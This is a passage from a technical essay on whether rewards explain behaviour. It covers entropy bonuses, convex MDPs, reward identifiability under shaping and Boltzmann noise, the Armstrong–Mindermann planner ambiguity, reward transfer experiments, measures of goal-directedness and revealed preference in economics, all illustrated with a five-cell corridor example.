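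Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to reconcile the entropy of an agent's actions with utility theory. The usual entropy bonus violates the independence axiom because it makes a random choice worth more than the average of its options. Pitis argues that independence should apply to chance, which the environment imposes on the agent, but not to choice, which the agent controls. Suppose two actions are each worth 10. At a temperature of 1, being able to choose between them adds ln 2, for a total of about 10.69, while an imposed coin toss between the same outcomes is worth 10.

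Pitis derives this bonus from further axioms. One of them makes an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Here the agent would lose ln 2 without either action, and the formula 1 − e^(−loss) gives each a probability of ½. Pitis acknowledges that this assumption is strong and that the derivation relies heavily on it. The result also depends on what counts as a separate option. If a language model has eleven equally good replies and ten of them are paraphrases of one another, it chooses one of the ten about 91% of the time.

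The derivation shows that an agent can coherently value choice, but it does not turn that value into an ordinary reward. Two agents can face the same outcomes with the same probabilities and value their situations differently because only one of them is choosing. This supports theories such as the maximum occupancy principle, which treat the agent's freedom to act as valuable, though Pitis leaves the designer to decide whether an agent should value that freedom.

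### Rewards that change during learning

A reward-first theorist can also reply that maximising rewards is enough to achieve goals like high entropy, provided the rewards can change. Zahavy and colleagues study convex Markov decision processes, in which the agent minimises a convex function f of the frequencies d(s, a). Standard reinforcement learning is the special case where f is a weighted sum. The framework also covers imitating an expert, respecting limits like the courier's, and exploring as evenly as possible.

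They turn the problem into a game between two players. One sets the rewards and the other learns a policy that maximises them. In the simplest version, the reward for each state and action is minus the slope of f at the average frequencies so far. To maximise entropy, f is Σ d ln d and the reward is −(ln d + 1). Suppose the corridor agent has spent 80% of its time in cell 1 and 20% in cell 5. Cell 1 earns −0.78 and cell 5 earns 0.61, so the agent learns to go to cell 5. Once it has spent more than half its time there, cell 1 earns more.

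The average of the agent's policies approaches the even mixture, although each individual policy may head for just one cell. Under suitable conditions, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K rounds. But the last reward does not specify the goal, because both cells earn −0.31 when the frequencies are equal, and an agent given only that reward could stay in cell 1 forever.

This result strongly supports reinforcement learning as a method, because any algorithm that can maximise an ordinary reward can help solve these problems. It supports the reward hypothesis less well, because the function f defines the purpose, and the rewards are temporary instructions calculated from f and the agent's history.

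### Existence without construction

Eli Sennesh, another participant in the Sensorimotor AI debates, objects to rewards for a different reason. According to Sensorimotor AI, he complains that the reward function is a deus ex machina resting on a "non-constructive existence proof" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The theorem establishes that some function describes an agent's behaviour if the agent behaves coherently, but it does not show how to find that function or how a brain could implement it.

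This misdescribes the mathematics. The usual proof builds the utility from break-even points, as with Paris and Rome, and Li has checked it with the proof assistant Lean. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the reward and discount. It compares outcomes of three kinds: each possible step, each step taken twice in a row, and the empty history. A corridor with five cells and three actions has 31 such outcomes. The algorithm sorts them by preference, then finds each break-even point by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. Ten comparisons narrow a probability to within a thousandth.

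The reward for a step is its utility on a scale where the empty history has utility 0. If one step in cell 5 is worth 1 and two are worth 1.9, then r = 1 and 1.9 = 1 + γ × 1, so γ = 0.9. This construction works only for someone who already has the preferences, such as whether one step in cell 5 is better than a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. A designer may be able to answer such questions, but a rat can reveal only some of its preferences by choosing, and with a finished set of records there is no way to ask new questions.

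Sennesh's objection is therefore much stronger against the theorem as an explanation of behaviour. The theorem derives a reward from preferences, so it can't explain why the agent has those preferences. It also doesn't show that anything in the agent corresponds to the reward. Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning in the debates, replied that researchers have since built value functions into working systems, and that these help to explain learning as well as choice. That is a reason to look for value functions in brains, but evidence that brains have them must come from experiments.

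Sennesh wants theories to use quantities with physical units, such as the net energy a foraging animal gains per minute. In the opening session, summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 1* (2025), he proposed that agents minimise their distance from an optimal trajectory instead of maximising reward. That goal, too, is easy to write as a reward. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees could receive a reward of minus the squared error, which is −9 at 17 degrees. Sennesh accepts using reinforcement learning in such cases. The advantage of his approach is that an experimenter can measure a temperature without first knowing the thermostat's target.

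If an agent's complete ranking satisfies all five axioms, anyone who knows that ranking can calculate the agent's reward up to a positive scale factor. Recorded behaviour contains far less information than a complete ranking.

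## Does behaviour determine the reward?

The corridor records fit infinitely many rewards, even if the agent behaves optimally and we know its discount factor. These include a reward of 0 everywhere and any positive multiple of the obvious reward for being in cell 5.

One way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that an agent takes every equally good action at least occasionally. Under the zero reward all actions are equally good, so the agent would wander, which it never does in the records. But this assumption also excludes the obvious reward, under which pushing against the wall in cell 5 is as good as staying still. The obvious reward would need a small penalty for pushing to fit the records.

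### Potential shaping

A subtler change to the reward gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ never changes which policies are optimal. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns each state a number, called its potential. Whatever the agent gains from F by entering a state, it loses on the next step, so only the starting state's potential is left over. Every return from s therefore falls by Φ(s), regardless of what the agent does.

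Suppose the potential of each corridor cell is its number and γ = 0.9. The value of cell 3 falls from 8.1 to 8.1 − 3 = 5.1. The value of each of the three actions there also falls by 3, so moving right is still best.

| Action in cell 3 | Value before shaping | Extra reward | Value after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 8.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| stay | 7.29 | −0.3 | 4.29 |
| left | 6.561 | −1.2 | 3.561 |

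The shaped reward gives 0.8 for moving right from cell 1, 0.7 from cell 2, 0.6 from cell 3 and 0.5 from cell 4, and then 0.5 for each step the agent stays in cell 5. Someone who saw only these numbers might think they described a different agent, one that enjoys moving right, especially from cell 1.

The potential can also be the original value of each cell. The new reward is then 0 for every recorded action and only penalises departures from the recorded policy. In cell 4, for example, staying gives a reward of −0.9 and moving left gives −1.71. This reward is equivalent to the reward for being in cell 5, so as long as the corridor stays the same, we cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent wants to be in cell 5 or wants to follow the rule that leads there.

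Other bonuses do change behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. Potential shaping avoids this because the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding back, apart from the discount.

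Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. If we know the environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all of them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). We can choose any value Ψ(s) for each state, set the reward for each best action to Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and give every other action any reward below its own value of that expression. A penalty of 100 for moving left in the corridor would therefore fit the records too.

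### What noisy choices add

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, provided we know how it makes its mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a maximum-entropy agent, which follows a Boltzmann policy π with temperature T. They proved that the rewards consistent with π are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = T ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

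Here v can be any function of the state, and it is the value function for the resulting reward. The corridor has five cells with three actions each, so it requires 15 rewards. The three action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only ten independent numbers and leaves five free, one for each cell.

If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is T ln π(a | s), which is higher for actions the agent takes more often. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward to represent all those that would produce the same behaviour. It would explain the behaviour poorly, but no amount of data from the same environment could rule it out.

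Cao and colleagues say the difficulty arises because each choice depends on both immediate reward and expected future reward. Observing a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate the two. Suppose the second agent has γ = 0, so only immediate reward affects its choices. Under the original corridor reward, it would choose at random in cell 3, because all three actions earn 0 there. Under the reward shaped by cell number, the actions would earn 0.6, −0.3 or −1.2, and at a temperature of 1 the agent would move right 64% of the time. In the corridor, these two discount factors are enough to identify the reward up to an added constant.

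Behaviour in two environments can also determine the reward if the actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Whether the environments or the discount factors differ, we have to know that the reward stayed the same, which is a strong assumption if the behaviour comes from two different people. The differences also have to be large enough to measure. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the corridor calculation divides by 0.01, which magnifies errors in the estimated policies about a hundredfold.

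One environment is enough to determine the reward if the reward depends only on the state and chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between actions that lead to them. The corridor's states are connected in this way. If a Boltzmann agent with T = 1 in cell 3 moves right 2.46 times as often as it stays, cell 4 is worth ln 2.46 / 0.9 = 1 more than cell 3. Repeating this for neighbouring cells gives all the differences in value, and the rewards follow from the Bellman equation. This result relies heavily on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, which excludes any reward for the act of moving right. The recorded agent never makes a mistake, so these ratios don't exist for it.

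Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that histories ending at a known time can also help identify the reward. The agent has no future to consider on the last step and futures of different lengths on earlier steps, so one set of histories helps in much the same way as several discount factors. They studied agents that value entropy in deterministic environments. Where the agent can reach any state from any other, long enough histories identify the reward for each state and action, up to a constant, if and only if the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor above 1.

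Letting an agent stay put satisfies this condition because staying is a round trip of length 1. The condition fails if the agent must switch between two rooms at every step, because it then visits them in the same order whatever it prefers. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to learn what mice value in a maze to let the mice stay still.

The agent also needs some control over what happens. If its actions have no effect on where it goes next, a reward for being in one place makes no difference to its choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that behaviour can't fully determine the reward when some variables are outside the agent's influence, as is common in practice. For example, a farmer's choices might show whether she wants her crops to grow, but not whether she enjoys sunshine for its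 own sake.

### What different data leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind from a known environment. A comparison means asking someone which of two histories is better, and a lottery is a gamble over histories.

| Data | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any that keep the same actions optimal |
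| A Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping |
| Histories from a Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping, and any reward for steps out of the agent's reach |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | Positive rescaling, shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and any reward for steps out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of history | Any reward for impossible steps |

When chance affects an action's outcome, Boltzmann behaviour also does not determine how the reward is divided among the possible outcomes. In the slippery corridor, where one move in ten fails, a bonus of 0.9 for slipping and a penalty of 0.1 for moving successfully average out to zero. The reward could therefore favour slipping without affecting the agent's choices.

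Noisy comparisons are the most informative. If people choose between histories by a Boltzmann rule with a known temperature, how often they disagree shows how large each preference is, and comparing one step with an empty history gives the reward for that step directly. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal less, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. The advantage of noisy judges depends on knowing the exact form of the noise.

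*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results from finite lists of states and actions to much broader spaces, including continuous ones. For a fixed environment and starting distribution, the reward is still identifiable only up to shaping and changes to its values in cases that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also emphasises that richer data do not help if the reward can depend on both states and actions.

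Other researchers add assumptions to choose among the remaining rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a reward with few nonzero entries or a simple matrix structure. In the corridor, preferring few nonzero entries would favour the reward for cell 5 over the one shaped by cell number. This choice is sensible but would be wrong for an agent that really was rewarded for every move to the right.

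*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a game where one player responds to another. It looks for a reward that gives the responding player approximately the same best responses as the true one, instead of recovering the true reward exactly. This is a reasonable aim for someone who wants to predict the game, but it replaces the question of what the player wants with the question of what an observer needs to know about the player. The approach also still assumes a known rule for how the player chooses.

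### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how the agent chooses. They call whatever turns a reward R into a policy π a planner, p, so that

p(R) = π

An observer sees the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Behaviour therefore places no constraint on R without assumptions about p.

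If an agent picks right over left 9 times in 10, the inferred difference in value between the two depends on how the agent is assumed to choose. Doubling the assumed temperature doubles the difference, and assuming a perfectly anti-rational planner, which prefers actions to the extent that they are bad, reverses its sign.

| Assumed planner | Value of right minus value of left |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 2.2 |
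| Boltzmann, temperature 2 | 4.4 |
| Anti-rational Boltzmann, temperature 1 | −2.2 |
| A habit of going right 9 times in 10 | Anything |

This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. If the true difference could be either 2.2 or −2.2, a helper that always chooses right for the agent could lose 2.2, while one that tosses a coin loses 1.1 on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that whatever a helper does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

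The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of three degenerate pairs:

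- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation. Negating both the planner and the reward in any pair also adds almost nothing to the program, because minimising a reward is no more complicated than maximising one.

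Armstrong and Mindermann further argue that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than the degenerate pairs. For example, it would have to specify how much irrelevant information, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a realistic account.

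Simplicity may still be useful despite this result. Suppose an agent finds its way to water in a thousand different mazes. The shortest program for its behaviour would probably contain a map-reading procedure and a representation of water, because a list of a thousand routes would be much longer. But we could not tell from the program's length whether water was a goal, something the agent was trying to avoid but approached by mistake, or just part of a complicated habit.

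If what an agent "wants" simply means what it reliably brings about, then the sign is only a label. This definition works well for a thermostat, but it is awkward for people because it implies that nobody can fail consistently. A beginner who loses every game of chess would have to want to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more evenly balanced example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. He has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Both rewards explain the call, even though they are opposites. Her reasoning could show which one she has if we could read it, but we would have to know which parts of her brain represented the odds and which represented Bob.

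### When the assumed rule is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner and hope it is close enough to the agent's own. Using the wrong temperature for a Boltzmann agent is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, so the same actions remain best. Misjudging how patient the agent is can do more damage.

Suppose an agent in cell 4 can collect either a treat in cell 5, one move away, or a treat in cell 1, three moves away. The agent values the distant treat three times as much, but its discount factor is 0.5. The discounted values are therefore 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the near treat and 0.5³ × 3 = 0.375 for the distant one, so the agent always goes right, to the near treat. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will wrongly conclude that the distant treat is worth at most 0.9 / 0.9³ = 1.23 times as much as the near one. Seeing the same choice ten thousand times would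 make the observer more confident without correcting the error.

Boltzmann models also treat mistakes as independent of one another. If a person plans every evening to go running but stays in bed every morning, such a model would infer that they prefer staying in bed. That may be true, but the model does not account for the possibility that the same weakness might affect the person every day.

Skalse and Abate analyse such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even a mild mismatch between the assumed rule and the real one can lead to a very inaccurate reward. The identifiability theorems do not rule out such errors, because each theorem assumes that the rule is correct.

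### Narrowing the possibilities

Interventions best resolve ambiguity about the reward when the planner is known. According to Cao and colleagues, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an experimenter who watches an optimal agent in suitably chosen environments can identify a reward for states up to scale and an added constant. Interventions also rule out simple habits, as when someone swaps the corridor's controls and the agent still reaches cell 5. But they cannot distinguish a rational planner from an anti-rational planner with the reversed reward, because the two behave the same way in every environment.

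Another option is to ask people what they want, which adds a second kind of data. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other leaves open. They add that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a second environment may help more than a second kind of data. Stated preferences also come from a planner, so they can mislead. Alice might be too embarrassed to admit that she wants Bob to win, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

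The remaining option is to make assumptions about psychology. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Some researchers build particular weaknesses, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and infer them together with the preferences. Another proposal is to treat biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they do not.

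A modest assumption about the reward can help us distinguish between planners. Suppose the agent that picks right 9 times in 10 likes money, and we add a payment that it values at 1 whenever it picks left. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 would now pick right 77% of the time, and one with a temperature of 2 would pick right 85% of the time. An agent acting from habit would stay at 90%, and an anti-rational agent would rise to 96%. One experiment can therefore distinguish all four planners in the table, but only because we assumed that the agent likes money. If it might dislike money, a rise to 96% would fit a rational agent that dislikes money just as well.

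## Does a recovered reward say more than the behaviour?

Every policy maximises some reward, such as the one described earlier that gives 1 for each step that matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Shah (2018) points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that such a reward exists even for a robot that only twitches, and for a program that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

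Few people would say that the twitching robot has a purpose. Shah concludes that we learn nothing about an agent's goals from the fact that its behaviour maximises something. It would be different if the agent stored a utility function and consulted it, because a stored function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. That is plausible, but we can't check what an agent stores from a record of its behaviour alone.

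A reward constructed this way only restates the policy. To count as the agent's purpose, a recovered reward has to do something that a list of actions can't. The obvious candidate is predicting what the agent will do when its actions no longer have the same results.

### Joining the ends of the corridor

Suppose someone removes the end walls of the corridor and joins cells 1 and 5. An agent in cell 2 can now reach cell 5 in two moves by going left, or in three by going right as before. With a reward of 1 for each step in cell 5 and γ = 0.9, cell 1 is worth 9 and cell 3 is worth 8.1. Moving left from cell 2 is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and moving right is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. An agent that maximises this reward will turn left, which it never does in the records.

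Another possible reward is the old advantage function, which measures how much worse each action was than the best one in the original corridor. Moving right from cell 2 earns 0, and moving left earns 0.9 × 6.561 − 7.29 = −1.385. This reward fits the original records just as well, but in the joined corridor it keeps the agent going right. Pushing right in cell 5 earned 0 when there was a wall there and still earns 0 now, so the agent loses nothing by continuing and could circle forever.

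All the rewards below fit the original records.

| Reward | First move from cell 2 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5, 0 elsewhere | left | stays in cell 5 |
| 1 for each recorded action | right | stays in cell 5 |
| Old advantage of each action | right | stays in cell 5 or circles |
| The number of the cell | right | stays in cell 5 |
| Distance from cell 1 | right | stays in cells 3 and 4 |

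The old advantage fails because it penalises the action "left", whose consequences have changed. Potential shaping avoids this if the bonus depends on the cells the agent actually moves between. With the old values as potentials, the new move from cell 1 to cell 5 earns 0.9 × 10 − 6.561 = 2.439. Going left from cell 2 is then worth −1.385 + 0.9 × 2.439 = 0.81, compared with 0 for going right, so the agent goes left.

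An agent that turns left is not just repeating its old moves. Turning right is harder to interpret, because the agent may be acting from habit, may value cells 3 and 4 enough to prefer the longer route, or may not have learned that the ends are now joined.

### Rewards that survive a change

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to recover rewards that would pass this kind of test. Their method trains the learner against a classifier, as Ho and Ermon's does, but gives the classifier a special form:

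D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If f could be any function of the state and action, the best f would be the expert's advantage function, which Fu and colleagues call an "entangled" reward. Splitting f into g and h lets h absorb the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant and h recovers the value function. For the corridor agent's move from cell 4 to cell 5, f = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The learner takes only g to the new environment.

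The conditions that make a state-only reward identifiable from one environment also make it portable. Fu and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, if the reward explains the expert's behaviour, it will lead to the right behaviour under any dynamics. They also state the converse, that no other kind of reward transfers to all dynamics. This is true of rewards for actions, but the shaped reward for moves between cells is an exception.

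In one experiment, a simulated agent learned to reach a goal by going round one side of a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go round the other side. Only the method with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In a second experiment, they disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, while an ant that learned to walk again using the recovered state-only reward scored 130.3. The retrained ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which the intact ant had never done. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the recovered reward was useful but far from perfect.

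On a simulated cheetah whose body and surroundings stayed the same, the restriction to states lowered the score from 1839.8 to 891.9.

Watching experts in two environments may not be enough to remove this restriction, although the results on identifiability suggest it could be. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can satisfy the formal condition and still be nearly useless. In its example, the experts prefer state 1 to state 0 but have no control in the first environment and almost none in the second. The opposite reward, which favours state 0, therefore explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, that reward makes it leave.

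An angle θ measures how much two environments differ. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour, and θ is small if the two sets nearly coincide. For a given error in explaining the experts, the guaranteed limit on the loss in other environments is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this limit about 66 times larger. A reward recovered from a single expert comes with a guarantee only for environments similar to the expert's own. The theorems also assume that the expert sometimes takes worse actions, which the corridor agent never does.

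Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environment to watch the expert in. It picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one test, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten small random environments, and the researchers then tested it in 1,000 new ones. The training environments either all differed from one another to a similar degree or included some near-duplicates and some outliers. The table gives the learner's loss in the worst of the new environments, multiplied by 100.

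| What the learner used | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied policy, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward recovered from one environment worked less well in new environments than the copied behaviour did, so expressing behaviour as a reward is not enough to make it transfer. The reward's advantage came from the variety of the demonstrations and, in the uneven set, from choosing them well.

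In a further test with mazes, the learner often chose unsolvable ones. If walls cut off every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders evenly, which shows that it doesn't prefer any of the squares it can reach. We could similarly learn something about what an animal wants by watching how it behaves when it can't get it.

Two other projects start with demonstrations from a single environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers cases such as drivers who demonstrate on a test track while the learner must drive in a city. Because many rewards fit the demonstrations, the method first fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. It then estimates the reward and the new behaviour together, so that errors in the reward do less damage to the behaviour. The initial choice strongly affects the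 result. In the corridor, setting the reward for every recorded action to 0 would select the old advantage function and keep the agent going right.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, because they consider picking any one reward too optimistic and planning for the worst one too cautious. The average depends only on the expert's policy and the states it visited, so it contains no information about the expert that the behaviour lacks. It is still useful because a planner can combine it with a new map or a spending limit, which is hard to do with a list of actions.

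In the experiments by Fu, Schlaginhaufen, Villin and their colleagues, the experts acted on a reward that the researchers had chosen. Such experiments can show that a method recovers a reward when there is one, but not that a rat or a person has one.

### Adapting without a reward

A behaviour-first theorist can reply that adapting to change doesn't require a reward. An agent that has learned to reach any cell on command, and has a model of the corridor, only needs to learn about the new link. If someone then commands it to reach cell 5 from cell 2, it will plan the shorter route and turn left.

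Contrastive learning, which scores each action by how likely the goal is to follow it, would also adapt after some new experience. Suppose the agent wanders in the joined corridor, choosing left, stay and right equally often. With γ = 0.9, a later state drawn after a random delay has a 0.197 probability of being cell 5 if the agent first moves left from cell 2, and 0.148 if it first moves right. The agent therefore learns to go left.

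The ant experiment does not test this reply, because the copied policy was fixed while the agents with rewards could practise in the altered body. Villin and colleagues' results partly support the reply. A policy that imitated experts in several environments, without recovering a reward, came close to the best reward-based method when those environments were evenly varied, but did much worse when they were not. However, it was a single policy for all environments, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that plans with a model.

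The command "reach cell 5" is also easy to write as a reward. The two descriptions agree in this case, but that doesn't show that reward comes first. The joined corridor test distinguishes goals from habits, and both the command and the reward pass it.

A reward specifies more than a destination when the agent has to weigh reaching it against something else. Suppose there is a penalty for leaving cell 2 to the left. Under the cell-5 reward, the agent should accept a penalty of up to 8.1 − 7.29 = 0.81, where a single step in cell 5 is worth 1. The goal of reaching cell 5 doesn't by itself imply such a limit. But the original records don't determine the limit either, because they fit a discount factor of 0.5 equally well, which would lower it to 0.25. To find it, an experimenter would have to raise the penalty until the agent changed direction.

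### Measuring purpose in behaviour

Other researchers have tried to measure whether behaviour is purposeful at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a record. A "device" follows a table of reactions, while an "agent" pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | h) = M_agent(h) / [M_agent(h) + M_device(h)]

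where each M is the average probability that explanations of that kind give to the recorded actions.

They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device tables specified a move for each combination of the last move and what was in front of the triangle, and the four balloons were the possible goals. The method classed running in circles and following walls as device behaviour. It classed going straight to a balloon as agent behaviour, with odds of about 940 to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. A hundred random moves were 92% likely to come from a device, though neither explanation fitted them well.

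Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which explanations the observer considers. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device explanation was the better one until the researchers allowed agents to change their goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer. They also don't require an agent to plan. A neural network that plays Go may simply react to each position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. For the corridor agent, describing a goal has less of an advantage, since "go right until you reach the wall, then stay" is about as short as "go to cell 5".

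MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a given utility function, they consider Boltzmann-like policies π_β, where β is the inverse of the temperature, and choose the β that predicts best:

MEG(π) = max_β E_π[Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k))]

MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness, and k is the number of actions available. Suppose a mouse chooses once between left and right, so k = 2, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, its MEG score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that side a probability of 80%, and the score is about 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0.

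In the original corridor, with cell 5 as the goal, each recorded move to the right adds ln 3 = 1.10. Each step staying in cell 5 adds only ln(3/2) = 0.41, because pushing against the wall would have served the goal equally well. An agent that made the same moves from habit would get exactly the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure concerns behaviour in the usual conditions, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely predict behaviour well in those conditions.

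Their experiments used a small windy grid with a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as the researchers made an optimal policy more random. They also fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But when the program could search for the utility function itself, the score stayed high as the target grew, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so appeared to be aiming for that part.

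An agent that always avoids the cheese scores as high on the measure as one that always finds it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the first agent's score a negative sign. If the utility function may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as Shah's recipe would suggest. Someone therefore has to decide which outcomes the utility function may refer to, such as the mouse's final position. The calculation also requires trying out other policies in the environment, so a record of past interactions is not enough.

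In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that experiments can't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for something else and see what the mouse does, but each experiment leaves further distinctions untested. They also object that the measure treats the agent as if it acted alone. If two mice compete for the cheese, a move away from it may be a bluff or a mistake, and judging which requires a theory of what each mouse thinks the other will do.

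*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what an observer must decide first, including where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Without these decisions, one could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

These arguments show that the answer depends on a choice of description, but they don't show that all answers are equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame can still measure it wrongly. Once an observer decides that the outcomes of interest are cells, not actions, the joined corridor can disprove a hypothesis about the agent's goal.

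### Choice and preference in economics

Economists have had a similar dispute since the 1930s. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of demand without utility, using only what people buy at given prices. His main requirement was that choices be consistent, so someone who buys bundle A when they could have afforded B should never buy B when they could have afforded A.

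Suppose tea and coffee cost 1 each, and a shopper with 4 to spend buys three teas and one coffee. They could have bought one tea and three coffees for the same money. Later, coffee costs 2 and the shopper has 7. If they now buy one tea and three coffees, they violate the requirement, because their earlier choice would have cost only 5. A single purchase can't violate it, so the theory is testable only because it compares choices in different circumstances, as the joined corridor does. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger version, which also rules out longer cycles, makes it possible to construct a utility function from demand, which brought utility back as something economists derive from choices.

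Amartya Sen doubted that consistency could be judged from choices alone. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines a guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing reverses, which makes sense to anyone who knows about table manners. Treating "the last apple" as a different option restores consistency, much as a reward-first theorist adds to the state, but we can't tell from the record which distinctions matter to the guest.

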